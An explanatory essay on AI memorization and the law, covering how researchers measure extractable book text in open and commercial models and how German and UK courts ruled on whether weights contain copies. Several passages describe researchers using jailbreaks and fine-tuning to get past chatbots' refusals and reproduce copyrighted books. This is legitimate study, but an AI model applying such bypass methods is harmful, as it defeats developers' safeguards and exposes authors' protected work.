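# Should AI rules judge what a model knows or what it outputs?

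## What a model stores and what it outputs

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict how a piece of text is likely to continue. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous collection of documents and adjusting the weights until its predictions fit. Much of what the weights retain is general, such as grammar or how to write a sorting program, but some of it is as specific as whole pages of individual books. Users may never see those pages, because developers usually train a chatbot to decline requests for them and may also add filters. Latent knowledge means the text, facts or skills that the weights encode, whether or not they show in normal use. An output is the text, image or action that the model produces in response to a particular input. A rule about AI can apply to either, and a product that passes a rule about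 one can fail a rule about the other.

GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, declines when asked directly for a long passage from a copyrighted book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that after fine-tuning, or further training, on other books, the model could be made to reproduce 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's children's novel *Coraline* in word-for-word runs of 50 words or more. The fine-tuning data did not include *Coraline*, so the text must already have been in the model's weights. The paper shows this more directly with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has published the weights of both its base version and its chat version. The base version reproduced a great deal of the books tested, while the chat version reproduced almost nothing until fine-tuning brought most of the text back.

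A court or regulator could judge GPT-4o by the passage in its weights or by the refusal that users see. AI companies have tended to deny that their models contain such passages. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Whether that is right depends on what it means for a model to store something.

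### How training text becomes weights, and weights become text

Before training, software cuts every document into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model itself is a neural network: layers of small computing units, with a weight on each connection that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one to come next. The training program compares that forecast with the token that did come next in the document. It then shifts the weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. In symbols, for a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it lowers the loss

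$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $q_\theta$ for the probabilities they give. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to what the documents contain. After trillions of tokens the developer stops, and the weights stay as they are until someone trains the model again.

No step in this procedure saves a document in a particular place. Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist, point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that even the people who build a model typically cannot say what it has retained or where. Lemley and Cooper still think "store" is technically the right word, because the weights hold information about the documents that determines the probabilities. After "The dog barked at the", a trained model may give "cat" a higher probability than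 "moon" because of what was in its training data.

The weights yield only probabilities for the next token. A separate piece of software, the decoding rule, turns these into text by picking one token, adding it to the end of the input and running the network again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a model with fairy tales in its training data will follow "once upon a" with "time" on every run. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, so "Harry" is usually followed by "Potter" but occasionally by "Truman". A common compromise, top-*k* sampling, draws only from the *k* most probable tokens.

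Under random sampling, the chance that a prompt $p$ leads to a whole passage $y$ of $\ell$ tokens is the product of the chances of the tokens in it:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Small differences per token compound quickly. Take a passage of 50 tokens and suppose that the weights give each correct token a probability of 0.99, given the ones before it. Sampling then produces the passage in about three runs out of five. At 0.9 per token it does so in about one run out of 200, and at 0.6 in about one out of 120 billion. Greedy decoding prints the passage every time in all three cases, since the correct token is always the most probable one. (In practice, differences in hardware and numerical precision can disturb even greedy decoding a little.)

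A model's weights do not change from one run to the next; its outputs vary because of the decoding. So a statement that a model "outputs" some passage is incomplete without the prompt, the decoding rule and the number of attempts. The weights of an open-weight model are free to download, run and modify, so anyone who downloads one can choose all three. Customers of a closed chatbot have much less control over the decoding.

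### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A model has memorized a passage when training has led it to give that passage an unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper give two examples from Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model in Meta's series. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2 per cent match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting and in American versus British spelling. The same procedure did not reproduce *Sandman Slim*, a Richard Kadrey novel that was also in the training data. The model wrote fluent first-person narration, but not Kadrey's text. A text's presence in the training data therefore does not establish that it is in the weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 13 open-weight models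 and found that the amount memorized varied by model and by book.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay for lawyers, treat memorization as a property that a model acquires in training. On their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could, by any means, reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction and regurgitation come later, when the model runs. Extraction is deliberate: a person sets out to get memorized training data and succeeds. Regurgitation, in the narrower of the two senses in use, is reproduction that the user did not seek. (Cooper and Grimmelmann use the word for any reproduction, whatever the user wanted.)

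AI developers have begun to cite users' intentions in their defence. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over near-verbatim copies of its articles, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had probably manipulated the prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that by the newspaper's logic a toothpick also infringes copyright, because someone with a suitable way of measuring its length and translating it into text could read any article from it.

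A capable model will repeat a text contained in its prompt, whether or not the text was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this and found equal rates of repetition for training text and other text, so this kind of output is not evidence of memorization. But Llama produced a *Harry Potter* novel when the prompt contained only a snippet of it.

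Failed extraction proves much less than successful extraction. Another prompt may work, and Cooper and colleagues found memorized passages that are far too improbable to appear in any feasible number of samples. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, are more sceptical of extraction altogether. Lemley and Cooper read them as arguing that prompts and prior knowledge shape the result too much for it to show what the weights encode. Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt affects whether a memorized passage appears in the output but has no effect on whether the model memorized it in training. Their reply is persuasive for long passages, provided a check shows that the prompt did not supply the text.

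*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) cautions that what targeted extraction can obtain from a model does not predict what appears in standard use, and there has been little research on how often models regurgitate training text.

### The model and the system around it

Chatbot customers use a system made up of the model and the instructions, filters and monitoring the company builds around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its September report on their abilities, tests and risks, describes two products with "identical model weights". Fable is open to the public and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is available to vetted users, with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to measure what the public would get.

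For the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic explained that separate AI systems called classifiers screen incoming requests and send risky ones to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 then answers without using Fable's weights.

Some refusals come from the model itself, because training a chatbot to decline certain requests changes its weights. That training is how the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B came to reproduce so little text. Filters and trained refusals are both forms of output suppression, which stops a text from appearing without removing it from the model. Someone who obtains the weights no longer faces the filters, but still needs fine-tuning or a clever prompt to get past the trained refusals.

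Companies also differ in how strictly they keep their models from outputting stored text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2025 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request to continue a book word for word, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers worked around their safeguards.

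### Text, facts and skills

Weights hold facts as well as exact text, and a model can keep a fact from a book without keeping the wording. In the failed *Sandman Slim* experiment, the model reproduced none of Kadrey's pages but named his hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned.

Facts are harder to police than text because they have no fixed form. A filter that compares outputs with a database of protected books can catch a page of *Coraline*, but a model can reveal someone's home address or diagnosis in many different phrasings or in another language. A model's answers also don't clearly show what its weights store, because it can guess or decline to answer. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on factual questions without letting them look anything up. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Some of the additional correct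 answers may therefore come from attempting more questions rather than from storing more facts.

A skill may have no source text, in which case nobody could remove it by finding and deleting a document. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The company had not explicitly trained the models for this task, but those in the Mythos class outperformed specialised protein models. To find out whether a model has such an ability, testers have to set it tasks and work to get its best performance, which is known as elicitation.

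A rule written for copyrighted text, personal facts or dangerous skills can work badly when applied to another of the three. Copyright protects wording but not facts, so a court enforcing a ban on holding copies can compare two texts. It would have nothing to compare if the same ban were applied to a skill. A rule on personal facts has to deal with paraphrases, and with false statements about a person that match nothing in the training data. The danger of a skill depends largely on who is asking. The same answer about viral shells can help a gene therapist or a poisoner, which is why Anthropic offers the same weights with two sets of safeguards. A test of similarity to an original would not detect that danger.

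### Four points at which a rule can apply

Legislators and courts can apply a rule to a model's training data, its weights, what a person can obtain from the weights with a specified amount of effort, or the outputs that users receive. Copyright law has an example of each.

| Where the rule applies | Example from copyright |
|---|---|
| Training data | In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US court held that copying books to train a model was fair use. |
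| Weights | In November 2025 a Munich court found copies of song lyrics in OpenAI's model, a ruling now under appeal. |
| What a stated effort can obtain | Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy in a model only where extracting the work is straightforward. |
| Outputs | The *New York Times* alleges that OpenAI's models produce text substantially similar to its articles. |

The same facts can lead to different results depending on whether a rule applies to training data, weights or outputs. *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* were both in Llama's training data, so a rule about training data treats them alike. A rule about weights treats them differently because text from *Harry Potter* has been extracted from the model, at least until someone finds a way to extract *Sandman Slim* too. Under a rule about outputs, neither book matters until a user receives a passage from it, so a chatbot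 that reliably declines to provide passages complies.

The effect of a rule based on how much effort it takes to extract a text depends on the amount of effort the rule specifies. One short prompt is enough to extract *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o refuses a direct request for *Coraline*, but after a round of fine-tuning it outputs more than two-thirds of the book. A statute that specified only "reasonable effort" would leave a judge to decide whether fine-tuning is reasonable.

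## Measuring what can be extracted from a model

Researchers count the effort of extracting a text in queries, where one query is one run of the model on a prompt. Suppose that a prompt leads to a particular passage with probability $q$ on a single query. The chance that one query misses the passage is $1-q$, and the chance that $n$ independent queries all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. The chance of getting the passage at least once is therefore

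$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 0.001, a single query almost always fails. A thousand queries succeed about 63 per cent of the time, and about 3,000 succeed 95 per cent of the time. For any desired chance of success $c$, the number of queries needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring how exposed a piece of training data is by how likely the model is to generate it from a given prompt. Software can calculate this without running the model thousands of times, by feeding it the prompt followed by the real passage and multiplying the probabilities of each correct token. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 examples by also generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the two methods agreed. The shortcut requires access to the token probabilities, which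 anyone running an open-weight model has but customers of a closed chatbot often do not.

### Why greedy decoding undercounts

Google and Meta, among others, have reported a simpler figure when releasing models. The tester takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly using greedy decoding. Each passage takes one query and has a yes-or-no result.

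This test fails if even one correct token is not the model's top choice. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, a research model whose training data is public. Given the correct preceding text, the right token was the most probable at every position in the target passage except the 37th, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different token there and never returned to the text. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces the whole passage 16.2 per cent of the time, so 17 queries give a 95 per cent chance of getting it at least once.

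Such near misses are common. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of a failed energy company's correspondence that was in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of them from a mid-sized Pythia model, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04 per cent. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B appeared to leak more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling.

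Greedy decoding can also overstate how much training text ordinary users see. In the last section's example of a 50-token passage with a probability of 0.6 per token, greedy decoding produces the passage on the first attempt. Random sampling would need about 370 billion queries for a 95 per cent chance of producing it. A company that limits customers to a few sampled outputs may therefore expose less training text than it measures with greedy decoding.

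Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for how many queries, or what chance of success, should count as too risky. A developer might accept that a model reveals a stock phrase after three queries, but not that it reveals a phone number after thousands. Someone looking for credit card numbers can check each candidate elsewhere, so one success among many failures is enough to do harm.

The same formula applies to diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in varying order instead of writing from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that a model was more likely to reproduce training text exactly when it filled in the text in more, smaller steps. In these models too, $q$ depends on the generation settings as well as the weights.

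### Books in open-weight models

The latest version of *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covers 200 books and 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. The near-complete extraction of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B was an exception, and the result for *Sandman Slim* was more typical. The *Harry Potter* run used deterministic decoding, so its result did not depend on chance in sampling.

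An earlier version of the study, from 2025, put the memorized share of the first *Harry Potter* at 42 per cent and that of *Sandman Slim* at 0.13 per cent. Mark Lemley, one of its authors, told the newsletter Understanding AI that he had expected one or two per cent (*Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book*). The model's weights did not change between the two versions of the study. The 42 per cent counted only 50-token passages that sampling would reproduce at least half the time, and deterministic decoding can produce passages that sampling would reproduce much less often. Any claim that a model has memorized some percentage of a book therefore needs to include the threshold.

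### What the controls rule out

A model will sometimes complete a sentence correctly because the sentence is predictable. To separate this from memorization, researchers run the same test on text that cannot have been in the model's training data. Hayes and colleagues did this for Pythia, using emails it was not trained on. With 500,000 queries per passage, 4.4 per cent of the Enron passages in the training data had at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the output, compared with 0.3 per cent of the passages outside it.

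Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. They score a suspect passage by its probability and do the same for $N$ control passages of the same kind that the model never saw. They then compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high}}{N+1}.$$

A small $\hat{p}$ means that unseen text almost never scores as high as the suspect passage. For example, a tester who claims memorization only when $\hat{p}$ is at most 0.01 will wrongly flag an unseen passage at most 1 per cent of the time. This limit holds only if the controls resemble the suspect passages in every way except that the controls were not in the training data.

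One test used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set, and Wikipedia entries from before and after the training cutoff. With greedy decoding and a ten-token target, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages. It also completed 1.84 per cent of the unseen passages, about a quarter of the training rate, so a study without controls would have counted all the matches as memorization. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74 per cent for training passages and 0.04 per cent for unseen ones. Longer targets produce fewer matches, but each match is much better evidence of memorization.

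For whole books, the comparison is with a later book by the same author. For example, Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* was in Llama's training data, and her *Sunrise on the Reaping* appeared after the training cutoff. Cooper and colleagues moved a window through both books, computing the probability of each next 50 tokens given the previous 50. They used the highest probability in the unseen book as the threshold for *The Hunger Games*. They first had to remove older text quoted in the new book, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", because the model could have memorized it.

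For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds across four pairs of books ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. Unseen prose by the same author, sometimes with the same characters, never scored higher, so style, genre or good English cannot explain the probability of passages that do. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, was in the training data too, but only one of its windows exceeded the threshold. With each threshold raised 100,000-fold, to at most $10^{-16}$, 55.6 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorized.

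One matched book is a weaker control than thousands of matched Wikipedia entries, and it does not give a guaranteed error rate. This weakness hardly affects the result for *The Da Vinci Code*, because so much of the book clears even the stricter threshold.

Most of that memorized text would never appear through ordinary sampling. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ needs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ queries for a 95 per cent chance of appearing. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues take 100,000 queries as a realistic limit, which covers passages with a probability of about one in 33,000 or higher. Within that limit, only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted word for word. Allowing up to five token edits per passage raises the share to 18.7 per cent.

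Under one proposed definition, text counts as "extractable memorization" only if it both beats the control and comes out within a stated budget. By that definition, 68.5 per cent of the novel is memorized and 12.3 per cent is extractably memorized. This does not settle whether the other 56 per cent, which is memorized but not extractably memorized, is a "copy" in the legal sense. The budget also depends on who controls the decoding. A related paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), describes a search method that finds some low-probability passages with about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

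### Books in commercial chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues could not read token probabilities from the four commercial models they tested in August and September 2025, so they generated text and compared it with the books. They counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words. The table shows the best run for the first *Harry Potter* book. The listed costs cover generating the text but not finding a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

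| Model | Share of book reproduced | Longest passage | Cost | Jailbreak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

*Harry Potter* was far from typical. Across the eleven in-copyright books tested, most runs recovered 10 per cent or less. But Claude produced more than 94 per cent of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States: *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. No run on any of the four models recovered anything from the romance novel *The Duchess War* or from the control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four training cutoffs.

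Even the 4 per cent from GPT-4.1 comes to about 3,200 words. The study did not count text that merely resembled a book. It scored GPT-4.1's scenes with the characters and plot of *A Game of Thrones* at zero because the wording was new.

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, choosing those that extracted the most, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized. The figures also date from 2025, and by late November of that year Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its chatbot. In December the procedure still worked on some of the tested systems, three months after the researchers had warned the companies.

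The costs matter for any rule based on how much effort extraction takes. The Gemini run cost less than a new paperback and needed no jailbreak, so it would count as easy extraction under almost any definition. The Claude run cost far more than the book and required someone to deliberately bypass a safeguard.

### The dispute over "Alignment Whack-a-Mole"

Fine-tuning takes still more effort, and researchers disagree about how much text it brings out. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of excerpts from 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of a book, with individual verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out text by more than 30 other authors.

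A. Feder Cooper, who co-wrote the book studies above, thinks the headline figure is invalid. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), he says he published his objections because people involved in lawsuits were asking to cite the paper.

The main metric counts a word as memorized if it falls in any run of five or more words that matches the book. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Five-word phrases such as "two cups on the table" appear in ordinary prose, and the metric combines matches from 100 outputs per excerpt. Of the 243 combinations of book and model, 24 had reported coverage of 20 to 51 per cent but no matching run longer than 20 words.

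The prompts may also have supplied some of the wording. Each summary was about half as long as the excerpt and followed its order of events, and some contained exact phrases from the book. Liu and colleagues did not count any five consecutive words that appeared in both the prompt and the output. Cooper points out that a model could still rebuild a matching sentence from names and phrases scattered through the summary.

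Liu and colleagues could have measured both problems by running their procedure on books published after the models' training as a control, but they did not. They did try fine-tuning on synthetic stories instead of real books and described the result as near-zero extraction, but GPT-4o still scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale* under the headline metric. Cooper notes that a score of that size cannot be both negligible in a control and evidence of memorization in the main experiment.

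Cooper's last objection concerns cost, which the paper did not report. He estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. For that price, a user gets scattered fragments mixed with other text, and needs the original book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. He therefore rejects the suggestion that such outputs could replace buying the book.

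The current version of Liu and colleagues' paper breaks down the headline coverage by length of match. When the fine-tuning data came from a different author, 76.6 per cent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more. When it came from the same author, the shares were 89.8 and 1.7 per cent. These figures support Cooper's first objection, since most of the headline coverage comes from matches far shorter than the usual standard.

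A second analysis finds almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match the model produced. This is good evidence that the summaries do not explain the long matches, but it has little bearing on the short ones, where Cooper thinks leakage is most likely.

The third analysis compares each book with outputs generated for unrelated books to estimate how high the metric goes by chance. The average was 11.1 per cent, against 35.2 per cent in the same-author experiments and 48.5 per cent in the cross-author ones, so chance alone does not explain the scores. But these outputs were generated from summaries of other books, so the test cannot detect whether a book's own summary revealed some of its text. Detecting that would require a run on books the model had not seen, using their own summaries.

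The criticism does not apply to the long runs, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. In such runs, fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of *Coraline*, the highest share of any book, followed by 43.6 per cent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no run longer than 26 words from any of the 81 books, while the base version of Llama 3.1 405B produced one of 2,680 words. Cooper finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text in leading models, but the evidence so far shows this for a handful of popular books and not for the typical book in the study.

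Cooper has a stake in the dispute because he is defending a standard that his own papers use. His co-author Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in copyright cases, although he and Cooper state that Lemley had no clients as of July 2026. The breakdown by length in Liu and colleagues' paper supports the objection to five-word matches, so the objection does not depend on Cooper and Lemley's authority.

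### Facts that do not reach the output

Matching runs of words is no help with facts. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead tested whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They defined the model's knowledge of the question as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

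They scored the answers in two ways. External scores came from the probabilities the model gives to each answer's words, which also govern what it outputs. Internal scores came from a small classifier that the researchers trained to judge answers using the model's intermediate calculations. If $K$ is higher with the internal scores, the model holds factual knowledge that does not show in its outputs.

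In three open-weight models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40 per cent on average. For some questions, the internal scores ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts. This can happen by chance. Under the extraction formula, an answer with a probability of 0.001 per attempt has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts.

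This is weaker evidence of storage than an extracted page of *Harry Potter*. The classifier learned from labelled examples and judged answers it was given, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one. A model that ranks a person's correct address above several wrong ones has not disclosed the address to anyone who didn't already have it. Still, the experiment shows that asking a model questions, even many times, can miss facts its weights encode.

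### Success and failure as evidence

Successful extraction, once checked against comparable text the model was not trained on, proves that the extracted passages are in the weights, but not that the rest of the book is.

A model may have memorized a text even if attempts to extract it fail. GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter, which could have suggested that it had memorized no more. When Ahmed and colleagues made a more intensive attempt, chapter by chapter, they recovered additional text from the books they tested. Cooper and colleagues' test limits false claims of memorization, but not how much memorized text goes undetected. Developers face the same difficulty when they say that a model has unlearned something or lacks a dangerous skill.

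Failed attempts to extract a passage help estimate how many queries extraction would take. If a passage had a probability of 0.001 per query, 3,000 queries would produce it at least once 95 per cent of the time. So 3,000 failures are good evidence that the probability is below 0.001 for that prompt and those settings. A developer can therefore show that it meets a rule specifying the prompts, the decoding and the number of queries, but no number of failed queries would show that it meets a rule against holding the text at all.

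## Court rulings on whether a trained model contains a copy

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work. If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, the developer may infringe that right by making or keeping the model, even if no user sees the work. The Munich Regional Court accepted this argument for song lyrics in November 2025 and for music in July 2026. A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London rejected a claim over an image model. American judges have mostly decided their cases without ruling on whether a model contains a copy.

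### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which licenses music in Germany for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The songs included "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken", and the case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA argued that the models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests, as Taylor Wessing reported in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

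OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular texts but reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for outputs because they write the prompts. The court rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025.

The judges inferred what the model's weights contained from ChatGPT's answers. They compared those answers with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance. This comparison is an informal version of the control tests in the book studies. It works well for lyrics because a prompt that names a song supplies almost none of the lyrics.

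The token probabilities also supported the finding. They were "often close to 100%" for the memorized text, according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. If each token had a probability of 0.999, random sampling would produce an entire 200-token lyric in about four runs out of five.

The court took its legal test from Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". OpenAI's point that the weights contain only probability values therefore made no difference. The court also relied on earlier rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union, under which a work can count as reproduced even if people can perceive it only indirectly, with technical help. A song on a compact disc is a reproduction, for example, although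 nobody can hear it without a player.

The Munich court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, in the words of Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It counted the memorized lyrics and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers as separate reproductions (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, 2025). On this reasoning, a filter that blocked every answer containing the lyrics would end the infringement in the answers but not the one in the models.

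OpenAI's main defence was the exception for text and data mining. Article 4 of a 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it to analyse it automatically for patterns, trends and correlations, unless the owner has opted out. Anyone relying on the exception may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires.

The Munich judges accepted that the exception can apply to AI training but limited it to the copies that analysis needs. Examples include format conversions and back-ups made while assembling the training data, according to Conventus Law's account of the GEMA litigation. The court treated memorized lyrics as ordinary reproductions in the finished model because they do not help with analysis. It distinguished the case from a 2024 Hamburg ruling in favour of LAION, a non-profit that had copied a photograph while compiling a dataset.

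Jakub Wyczik objects to this reading in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post for the IPKat blog. He thinks the court mistook a side effect of training for copying and undermined the purpose of the exception. The objection has some force because developers typically cannot tell in advance which texts a model will retain. But an exception meant for analysis would be very broad if it also let a company keep complete song lyrics that its product reproduces on request.

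The court held that users were not responsible for outputs obtained with simple prompts, because OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. ChatGPT sometimes altered the words, but the original elements remained recognizable.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages. It rejected only GEMA's claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personality rights. *AI and Copyright Law* (2025), by the patent and trademark firm Grünecker, notes that the judges saw no need to refer the case to the Court of Justice. As of September 2026, the ruling was not final because an appeal was pending at the Munich Higher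 Regional Court.

### GEMA v Suno

GEMA's second case was against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs from text prompts. It concerned six works, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". Suno did not dispute training on them. According to the law firm CMS in *GEMA v. Suno*, Suno had obtained recordings from YouTube by stream-ripping (saving streamed music as files).

Suno argued that the outputs resulted mainly from GEMA's own prompts. It also said that US law permitted the training as fair use, and that a Munich court had no jurisdiction to assess that question. If German law applied, Suno said, its actions either were not relevant to copyright or were covered by exceptions such as the one for text and data mining.

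The court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. According to CMS, it held that storing the songs in the model infringed the reproduction right and that giving them to users infringed the right to make works available to the public. Suno must disclose its revenues from the infringement and pay damages, the amount of which the court has not yet set, according to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026).

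The court also made findings under US law, which Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* calls "fairly remarkable". *Court rules in favour of music creators*, published by GEMA, the winning side, says Suno broke US law by training the model in the United States and German law by storing and reproducing the songs in Europe. The US-law finding therefore concerns how Suno built its model and adds little on whether the finished weights contain copies.

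Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the holding as finding that training infringes if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. GEMA met that condition in both cases, so neither ruling settles how to treat text that appears only after a jailbreak, fine-tuning or 100,000 queries. The reasoning about storage could cover such text, since a work remains in the weights however hard it is to extract. But a judge who regards the simple prompts as essential to the finding could decline to extend it that far.

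### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. By the end of the trial, Getty had abandoned its claim that the training infringed UK copyright, because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its copyright claim over the model's outputs, after Stability blocked the prompts at issue. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, the remaining copyright claim was that Stability was liable for importing, possessing or dealing with an infringing copy.

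That claim is for secondary infringement, which targets people who trade in unlawful copies that someone else may have made. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to prove three things. First, Stability had to have imported Stable Diffusion into the UK or dealt with it there in one of the ways listed in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Second, the model had to be both an "article" and an "infringing copy". Third, Stability had to know, or have reason to believe, that the model was an infringing copy.

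Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on 4 November 2025 that an article can be intangible, as Wilkins explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (2025). She rejected Stability's argument that an article must be a physical object, which would have excluded a model that people download. A file holding a pirated film can therefore be an infringing copy even if nobody sells it on a disc.

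Getty lost on the meaning of "infringing copy". Under the 1988 Act, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. As Adde describes in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), Getty argued that if Stability had made the weights in the United Kingdom, the process would have infringed the copyright in its photographs. Training involved copying images, so Getty argued that the resulting weights were an infringing copy, whatever they contained.

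In Getty Images v Stability AI, the judge held that a model is not an infringing copy if it has never stored a copy of the work. She found that training on Getty's photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but that the weights had never stored any of the photographs. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

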